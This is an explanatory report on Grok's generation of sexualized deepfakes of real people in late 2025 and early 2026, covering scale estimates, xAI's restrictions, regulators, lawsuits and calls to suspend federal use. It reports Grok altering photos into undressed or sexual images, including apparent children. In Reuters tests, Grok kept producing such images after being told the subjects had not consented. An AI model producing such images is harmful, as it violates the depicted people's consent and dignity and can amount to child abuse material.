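# Calls to suspend federal use of Grok after the sexualized deepfake scandal of early 2026

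## What images did Grok produce, and what did xAI change?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of Musk's platform X had Grok alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok published the results on X. Most of the people were women, and some appeared to be children. Lawyers and researchers call such pictures nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or undressed images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. U.S. federal agencies had gained access to Grok a few months earlier. After the images appeared, advocacy groups asked the government to suspend its use of Grok, and senators questioned the Pentagon's plans to use it.

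xAI and X belong to the same corporate family. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, traces the structure. X Corp., which runs the platform, and xAI became sister companies under one holding company on March 28, 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the parent of that holding company on February 2, 2026. The names changed afterwards. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, lists "SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp." among the companies that Oregon sued that November and quotes a spokesperson for "SpaceXSI"; other reports write SpaceXAI. All these names refer to the business that began as xAI.

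Grok entered the federal government through two agreements in 2025. In July, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In September, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a "OneGov" agreement that any agency can use. It offered Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, until March 2027. xAI also committed engineers to help agencies set up the models, and agencies could move to paid subscriptions built to federal security standards. The agreement covers Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, which GSA describes as reasoning models. GSA did not list Grok Imagine, the image model behind the pictures on X.

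### The image feature

People can use Grok in several ways, and xAI's later restrictions did not cover all of them at once. xAI runs an account on X, @Grok, which answers any user who tags it in a conversation, and everyone who can see the conversation can see the answer. X also has a Grok chat window, where exchanges stay private unless the user shares a link. xAI also offers Grok through a separate app and website, where results are private by default.

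The @Grok account could make images from March 2025 and edit existing ones about a month later. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, which kept the face in the original photograph more recognizable after an edit. In August the Grok website added a "Spicy Mode" that allowed full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. On December 23 and 24 an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including pictures other people had posted. Clicking it took the user to the Grok website.

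Most of the public abuse went through @Grok. A user replied to someone's photograph and asked for a change of clothing or pose, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first large analysis by AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. The figures show that people routinely used Grok on other people's posts, but they do not measure consent, because they include ordinary questions as well as image requests. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

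"Undressing" apps had existed for years, but their users had to find the tool, upload a photograph and then find somewhere to share the result. On X, the photograph, the tool and the audience were already in one place, and the edits were free until January. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, told the New York Times that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites research showing that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok was posting several times as many sexualized images every day as the forum had videos, though videos and still images are not directly comparable.

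Musk's own posts helped draw attention to the feature, and interest rose sharply after he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Conger and colleagues count 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it, a fourteenfold rise. The "Edit Image" button had been live for most of the earlier period, so the button alone probably did not cause the surge. The comparison is imperfect because edits made with the button took place on the Grok website and are counted only if @Grok posted them.

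### Estimates of scale

CCDH published the largest estimate on January 22. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted in 11 days. CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini according to Red Hot Cyber, to assess whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and how old the person looked. A CCDH spokesperson told the South West Londoner that the organization had also reviewed the sample manually. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, including 101 of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X.

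The New York Times published its estimate the same day. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by eye. Bouchaud had earlier used a Google model to describe 20,000 images and checked 100 of them manually. The researcher Genevieve Oh made a fourth count, which covers a single day. It appears in the timeline that Harrison Dupré kept through January in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026).

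| Count | Period | Images examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million; about 23,000 of apparent children |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Women, in images that a model classed as sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
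| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000, not scaled up | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Grok's output over the day | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

Part of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million arises because CCDH included men and children, while the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If that share held for CCDH's images, its figure for women would be about 2.4 million. CCDH also covered two more days and counted all swimwear, while the Times chose a cautious threshold. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, somewhat below the Times average of 200,000. Four teams using different tools arrived at the same order of magnitude, which is better evidence of the scale than any single total.

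None of the four counts measured consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with people Grok invented from text descriptions. The total also includes swimsuit pictures that users requested of themselves. Describing these as "three million nonconsensual images" therefore overstates what CCDH found. The four counts are also too low in one respect, because they cover only what @Grok posted publicly. When the Canadian commissioner asked xAI for figures on its app and website, the company said it had no reliable way to produce them.

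The figures for children need more care because they rest on apparent age, which is how old a person looks to software or a reviewer. Apparent age can be higher or lower than a real person's age, and where Grok invented the face there is no real age to establish. Bouchaud's category of "18 years old or younger" also includes legal adults, and most of the 2 percent of images in it were not sexualized. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000, compared with CCDH's 101 in 20,000. The periods and definitions differ, but at Bouchaud's rate CCDH's total of 23,000 would fall to about 7,000. Even if all 101 of CCDH's classifications were right, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

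The evidence that Grok produced sexualized images of children is much stronger than the evidence of how many it produced. Reviewers at AI Forensics looked at the images, and some showed children who seemed to be under five. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted on January 2 that xAI's own acceptable use policy forbids the sexualization of children. In at least one case, the age comes from the person pictured rather than from her appearance. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that users had undressed her in a photograph taken when she was 14.

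### The restrictions and the tests

xAI and X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that they became aware of the problem on December 28. The same day @Grok posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualized attire, with estimated ages of 12 to 16. X Corp. started what it calls its crisis protocol, and staff began searching for offending posts. Removal was incomplete. Of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 percent were still on X on January 15, and pictures from deleted posts remained reachable through their direct links.

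The first restriction came eleven days after the companies learned of the problem. On January 8 by xAI's account, and January 9 in most press reports, @Grok stopped making images for users without a paid X subscription. The limit covered @Grok's replies on X but not the website. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* found that the website still produced undressed images without requiring a login, bank card or identity check. On X, the volume of images dropped sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users' share of image generations rose from 22 percent to virtually all of them, and Harrison Dupré wrote that subscribers could still undress people in images as before.

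xAI's version is more favorable. It told the commissioner that on January 8 it had also blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualized pictures of identifiable people. There is some support for this in AI Forensics' later sampling: the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10 percent on January 13 and 14, around the time X announced a broader ban and perhaps before it. A filter could explain the fall. So could the paywall, if the users it shut out had been making most of the sexual requests.

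X announced that ban on January 14. The @Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user worldwide. X and xAI said they would also block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, but did not name the places. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by then, and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

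xAI told the commissioner that on January 14 it had extended its block to the app and the website. But Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge all reported on January 15 that both still produced photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain, according to Harrison Dupré's timeline.

Reuters ran the most systematic test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other, asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, and told it stories in which the person had not agreed. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, it did so in 29 of 43 attempts. With so few attempts, the fall from 82 to 67 percent could be chance, and xAI did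 not answer when Reuters asked what it had changed between the two rounds.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test did not cover the most explicit material. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama received the same or nearly the same requests and produced no images. Companies could evidently build an image tool that refused these requests in January 2026. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called X's new safeguards "flimsy".

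xAI made more changes in the spring. It closed the image section of its app and website to non-paying users and capped what they could generate in the chat section. It also told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had improved the detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. In March, X Corp. reported that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner was not persuaded, because X Corp. did not say half of what, and xAI supplied no figures for the app and website. In June the commissioner concluded that the companies had put several layers of safeguards in place but had not demonstrated that they worked. That conclusion rests on missing evidence and does not establish that Grok was still failing at January's rate, although new sexual deepfakes made with Grok were still appearing in June. The success rates Reuters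 recorded are from January, so using them to describe Grok later in 2026 assumes that the spring changes had no effect.

### The defense from Musk and xAI

Musk first reacted publicly on January 2, when he responded with laughter to a picture of a toaster in a bikini. The next day he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* found that on January 7 and 8 Musk wrote or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features. xAI sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies" to reporters who asked for comment.

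On January 14 Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok and put the number at "literally zero". His wording arguably excludes most of the child images that AI Forensics described, which showed bikinis or transparent clothing. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) had appeared six days earlier. The foundation, a British body that finds and reports child sexual abuse material (CSAM, sexual imagery of minors), had seen users of a dark web forum boast of making sexualized and topless pictures of girls with Grok Imagine. Its analysts confirmed criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that "appears to have been created using the tool". This doesn't prove that Grok was the source, but it means a specialist organization had already publicly reported the kind of images Musk denied knowing about.

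xAI and X Corp. have mainly argued that users are at fault. They told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards. The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, and so had to account for what it produced. The companies' argument is also weak for the first weeks, because AI Forensics found that plain, direct requests were enough, and the Reuters reporters got their images while stating openly that the person had not consented. Before the scandal, xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of @Grok, where every result is public. It had also rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk given its existing safeguards.

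xAI has held to this line. In July 2026 it sued a man who, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. When Oregon and Virginia sued the companies in November, the spokesperson whom Silverman quotes called protecting children "non-negotiable" and blamed people who had been "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company had "acted promptly", the spokesperson said. The Canadian commissioner had looked at the same eleven days and called the response untimely.

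Holding users responsible also depends on finding them. xAI reports suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such tips. The center has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, and that more than 90 percent of its tips are useless as a result (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

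## What did regulators and prosecutors do about the images?

Governments responded within weeks, using very different laws. Communications ministries in Southeast Asia blocked Grok outright. Platform regulators in Brussels and London investigated whether X had managed a foreseeable risk. Privacy authorities examined whether the companies could lawfully use people's photographs this way, and prosecutors investigated possible crimes. The blocks took effect at once and were soon lifted. The investigations could lead to far larger penalties, but the main European ones were still open in December 2026.

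### Blocking

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on January 10. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines in the middle of the month. All three governments used their authority to make internet providers cut off a service. Such a block requires no finding against the company and carries no fine. The company loses users until it satisfies the government, although people with a virtual private network can usually get around it.

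Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia restored access largely in exchange for commitments from the company. Malaysia and the Philippines did so later in January, after the company told them it had added safeguards or would add them. Indonesia followed on February 1, after the company set out its measures in writing, on the condition that officials could block Grok again if it broke the rules. Reuters was still getting sexualized images from Grok at the end of January, but that is weak evidence of whether the company kept its commitments in Indonesia or the Philippines, because X had said it would apply some of its filters only in countries where the images were illegal.

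### Platform law in the EU and Britain

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Articles 34 and 35 of the act require very large platforms to look for "systemic risks" in their own services and reduce them (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, including illegal content and gender-based violence. It is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk report before launching Grok features that could seriously change those risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

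The Commission therefore has to show that X failed to examine or control a risk, not that each picture was illegal. X's own reports may supply some of the evidence. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case. X could argue that Grok is a separate product that its reports did not have to cover. That argument is weak for the @Grok account, which posts on X like any other account, but stronger for the separate app and website. The Commission has framed its case around Grok's functions within X.

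The Commission has an older case against X that is easy to confuse with this one. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users. The action plan it approved in July 2026 concerns that case and settled nothing about Grok (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The court challenge that the US Justice Department joined on X's side in September also concerns the older case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

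The older case, which led to the fine, took two years to investigate. The Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on December 3, 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Ten months without a decision in the Grok case is therefore not unusually slow. Vergnolle worries that the Commission may hesitate because of American pressure to enforce the act less, and that if it cannot act where children are involved, it will struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation.

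Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had acted sooner, contacting X on January 5 and opening a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on January 12. The act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against intimate image abuse and CSAM, and remove such material quickly once they know of it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), named after the company that provides X in Britain, puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing failure to comply, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

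The British act covers material that users share with each other or find through a search service, which includes pictures that @Grok posted on X. It generally does not apply when a chatbot makes a picture for one user without searching the web, so the same picture made privately on the Grok website could fall outside it. The exception is pornography, where the provider must use age checks to keep children out. Ofcom (2026) therefore announced on February 3 that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, though it was considering a case about xAI's age checks.

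On October 14 Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X. It had found that accounts with no proof of age could, in certain circumstances, still reach pornography behind X's age gates. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding. Ofcom is still investigating the part closest to the scandal, which is whether X did enough to protect people in Britain from illegal content, including nonconsensual intimate imagery and CSAM.

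### Privacy and criminal law

Privacy law can cover the creation of an altered image as well as its distribution, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody publishes the altered version. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead regulator for X across the EU, announced an inquiry under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on February 17. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data in this way, built data protection into the product, and carried out the impact assessment required for risky processing. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* gives the maximum fine as 4 percent of global turnover.

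Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced an investigation on February 3, the day Ofcom explained why it could not pursue the standalone Grok. The investigation covers xAI as well as X, and Grok's development as well as its use, so it can examine much of what Ofcom cannot. Neither the Irish nor the British privacy regulator appears to have published a decision by early December 2026.

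Canada's privacy commissioner reached conclusions in June. The Irish authority is still investigating a similar question, whether X assessed the privacy risks beforehand. Unlike the Canadian commissioner, it can impose a fine.

France is treating the matter as a possible crime, and its investigation is the only one of these European cases that could send an individual to prison. The Paris prosecutor opened it in 2025 over X's algorithms and later widened it to cover sexual deepfakes and complicity in spreading CSAM, among other suspected offenses. On February 3, investigators working for the prosecutor searched X's Paris offices for evidence. By March, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Proving this would greatly weaken the companies' argument that users are to blame. But it remains a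 suspicion, and the investigation had not produced a conviction by December.

### The United States

In the United States, the response came mainly from the states, and the federal government did little. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation the same month. On January 23, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI asking it to do more to prevent the images and remove those already made.

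None of these steps imposed a penalty. A letter from 35 attorneys general has no legal force, and a cease-and-desist demand is a warning that the state may sue. States can usually bring such a suit under consumer protection law. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts each image as a violation. Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, and their cases were only weeks old at the start of December.

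People whose pictures Grok had altered went to court themselves. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January. In March, teenagers who said that Grok's technology had turned their photographs into CSAM filed a proposed class action on behalf of minors. Vergnolle cites an amended complaint alleging that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and a Guardian report from September on accusations that xAI had trained Grok on CSAM. These are allegations, and the second is much more serious than anything the January tests could show, since testing what a model produces cannot establish what was in its training data.

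Unlike the European cases, the private suits face an obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Whether it protects a company whose own model made the picture is disputed. xAI's position that users bear primary responsibility for the content fits the statute's logic, because the user supplied the photograph and the request. The plaintiffs answer that no user drew the altered body and that the @Grok account belonged to xAI. For pictures on X, their argument about the account seems stronger than their first, because that account also published the pictures.

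The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, had already made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty and can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

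The act is poorly suited to the Grok scandal for three reasons. Its removal duty began four months after the images peaked. That duty requires platforms to take pictures down but does not require an AI company to stop its model from making them, so a private image on the Grok website may never trigger it. The act also defines an intimate image mainly by exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct, which probably excludes most pictures of adults in bikinis or underwear, the largest group in the January counts.

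No federal enforcement body appears to have brought a case against xAI or X over the images by early December 2026. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act and the older statutes on CSAM both applied in January. But prosecutors would have had to show that a company, and not just its users, knowingly published or produced illegal pictures, which is hard to prove about an automated account. The Justice Department went to court on the side of Musk's companies during the year. It made a filing against the EU fine in September, and Cook and Chan describe a July motion in a civil rights lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. Neither filing concerned the images or explains the lack of a federal case about them.

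### New rules

Britain changed its law first. On February 6 it became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. Previously, the law had covered sharing such images and threatening to share them. Parliament had already approved the new offense in 2025, but the scandal hastened its start. The offense applies to the person who types the request, even if the image never leaves a private chat. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

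The EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. The ban is in Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act, and has applied since December 2. It was added to a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* connects the calls for new rules with the Grok scandal. A lead negotiator quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act* said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban".

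The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the sale or launch of an AI system in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make such images, as a "nudification" app is. The second, which can cover general image tools that are open to misuse, is when the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities.

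Grok would have to be judged in the second situation. The Reuters test in January showed that Grok's failures were easy to reproduce and that the state of the art allowed a chatbot to refuse such requests. But the test did not cover full nudity, and the regulation does not ban partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered, such as an edit that puts a stranger into a bikini. The mid-January reports of photorealistic nudes from Grok's app and website come much closer to what the regulation forbids. However, the ban does not apply to images made in January, so a regulator would need examples from December 2 or later.

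Early enforcement has concentrated on how people find nudification apps. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not X, what they were doing to keep such apps away from users, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online that day, though one day is too soon to judge the ban. Vergnolle doubts that the ban was the right remedy because the EU already had rules that should have caught Grok and had yet to enforce them.

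### What changed Grok, and what is still open

The most important restrictions came before any of these cases could have reached a decision. The paywall on @Grok came three or four days after Ofcom first contacted X. At that point no country had blocked Grok, and neither British authorities nor the Commission had opened a formal investigation of the January images, so press coverage and the threat of action are likelier causes than formal action. By January 14, when X announced that @Grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothing, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the service and Ofcom had opened its case. California announced its investigation the same day. The blocks are probably the clearest example of official pressure working, because the companies had to offer safeguards to get their users back. But so many governments were applying pressure at once that nobody outside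 the companies can say whose pressure was decisive.

The restrictions can be traced more clearly to national law. Part of X's January promise applied only where editing pictures of real people to undress them was illegal, and IT Brief UK pointed out that protection might therefore differ between markets. Under that approach, making such edits a crime can change what Grok should refuse in a country, even if no one there prosecutes xAI. The approach also leaves the company to decide where the images are illegal.

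Ofcom's investigation has produced one confirmed change, a repair to X's age gates, which did not change Grok's image tool. Ofcom says it aims to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond, so a fine is unlikely before 2027. The Commission's Grok case, the Irish inquiry, the French criminal investigation and the suits by Oregon and Virginia are also unresolved. The Commission is taking comments on its guidelines for the nudification ban until January 8, 2027, and the final text may indicate how good a general image tool's safeguards have to be.

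## Who asked the government to stop using Grok, and on what grounds?

None of these investigations concerned the US government's use of Grok. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy nonprofit, led the campaign to end that use and began it four months before the images spread. It organized three coalition letters to Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. Members of Congress also wrote letters, but asked for information rather than a halt.

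### Three letters and a records request

Public Citizen (2025) and 31 other groups sent the first letter on August 28, 2025, after the Pentagon signed its contract with xAI and before GSA announced its agreement. They asked OMB to prohibit Grok throughout the federal government, mainly because of what the chatbot had written. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. The groups argued that such a model could not meet President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral models. They also objected that xAI had released no safety tests for Grok and that the government had published no evaluation of it. The letter already mentioned nonconsensual sexual images, as one of six examples.

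After GSA went ahead with its agreement in September, the coalition reduced its request from the ban it had sought in August to a suspension. In Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), 25 groups asked OMB on October 29 to suspend Grok until the office had determined whether the model complied with federal rules.

Thirty organizations signed the third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), on February 2. They made five demands of OMB:

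- suspend Grok under the GSA agreement until a full compliance review is complete;
- open a formal investigation into Grok's safety failures and into how the government came to approve it;
- state publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the executive order and OMB's risk standards;
- require disclosure of all safety tests and risk assessments before considering Grok for further use;
- explain the legal basis for keeping Grok available.

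Only the investigation was new. The other four demands closely follow the October letter.

The earlier letters had based the argument for suspension mainly on bias and falsehood. In February the coalition argued that the sexual images were enough on their own to require suspension, because OMB's rules tell agencies to stop using AI whose severe risks they cannot control. The images also gave the coalition evidence of serious harm to identifiable people, including apparent children. The February letter cited a rate of about one nonconsensual sexual image a minute on December 28. The January counts of all sexualized images, with or without consent, were far higher.

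OMB does not appear to have publicly answered any of the three letters. On July 14, 2026, Public Citizen requested OMB's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use by the Federal Government* (2026) covers completed reviews of Grok, OMB's role in approving it, and OMB's communications with xAI. The request is mostly limited to final decisions, probably because agencies can often withhold internal deliberations. Public Citizen wrote that, to its knowledge, OMB had not released any completed reviews of Grok. OMB may still have reviewed it privately. The law gives an agency 20 working days to respond, in this case until about August 11, but no response appears to be public.

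### Questions from Congress

No member of Congress appears to have demanded outright that agencies stop using Grok, though some came close in tone. At a House hearing on January 14, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, pressed Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on whether agencies were still paying for the chatbot. Kratsios said he had not been personally involved in the purchase, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. He declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the president or the Justice Department.

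Two days later Lofgren and 11 other Democrats wrote to Musk, asking why he had allowed Grok to make the images. They complained that restricting the image tool to paying subscribers had "monetized" the abuse (House Science Committee Democrats, *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images*, 2026). House Democrats wrote to Musk again in February. Musk could change Grok, but the agencies and the White House decided whether the government would keep using it.

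On February 9, six Democratic senators, including Jon Ossoff, Adam Schiff and Richard Durbin, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a list of questions (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's earlier failures or compared it with other models before announcing its plans. They also asked how the Pentagon would protect service members' data, and whether X or SpaceX could see what personnel typed into Grok.

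Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on March 15, after reports that the Pentagon would allow Grok on classified systems despite warnings from other agencies. Her letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) contains ten questions and document requests. She asked for the agreement, the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI, and details of any testing. Her main concern was that Grok might leak military secrets or be vulnerable to cyberattack, and she cited the images of children as one of several signs that it lacked adequate safeguards. Answering the questions in both letters would not have required Hegseth to stop using Grok.

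### Do the rules require agencies to stop?

In January, J.B. Branch, a lawyer at Public Citizen who later signed the records request, made the legal argument for suspension in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*. Branch argued that agencies must reassess their approval of an AI system when evidence of new risks appears, and must stop using the system if they cannot adequately reduce a severe risk. He also argued that agencies can suspend Grok under their existing powers, without waiting for Congress.

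The duties to reassess AI and to stop using it come mainly from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It requires agencies to monitor AI after deployment, update their impact assessments and stop using it when they cannot control the risks. But these duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on, for example, someone's rights, health or access to public services. Diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who receives benefits are all presumed to be high-impact.

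The coalition relied on a sentence in M-25-21 that tells agencies they "must cease the use of the AI" when they cannot properly reduce its risks. That sentence directly follows one about high-impact AI, though read alone it seems to cover any AI system. The detailed instructions also tell agencies to discontinue a "particular high-impact use case" that breaks the rules, so the duty applies to specific uses of a model rather than to the model as a whole. An agency might have to stop using Grok to judge benefit claims while another office kept using it to summarize reports. A month later, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) came closer to this reading, describing the required reviews as reviews of "high-impact" AI.

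M-25-21 also defines risk in terms of an agency's own decisions and actions, so a deepfake that a member of the public makes on X does not clearly count. The coalition's best support is a passage that lists as a source of risk outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions." That could apply if federal employees could make such images with their agency's version of Grok, but the coalition gave no evidence that they could.

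Even for high-impact uses, agencies had until April 3, 2026, two months after the third letter, to document that they were following the required practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, and small pilot programs are exempt under certain conditions. These allowances complicate Branch's most specific example, a Grok pilot at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. The Energy Department listed the pilot's testing and impact assessment as "in-progress" while staff were already using Grok. That looks careless, but it would break OMB's rules only if the use was high-impact and did not qualify for the pilot exemption.

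The February letter cited both M-25-21 and a second memorandum, M-25-22, for the duty to discontinue, but M-25-22, which covers how agencies buy AI, supports that duty less than the coalition suggested. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the text of M-25-22, only advises agencies to set criteria for ending the use of an AI system "where practicable". It also applies only to contracts whose solicitations came out on or after about September 30, 2025, and to later extensions of older ones. GSA announced the Grok agreement on September 25, so the agreement probably falls outside M-25-22 unless GSA extends it, although M-25-21 covers AI that agencies already have.

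Neither memorandum covers AI used as part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems as ones that handle classified information, intelligence or military command, among other things, but generally excludes routine administrative software such as payroll. The Pentagon's classified networks are therefore exempt, but the Pentagon as a whole is not. The coalition's argument from OMB's rules is weakest for those networks, where a failure by Grok could do the most damage. Other Pentagon policies on responsible AI still apply there.

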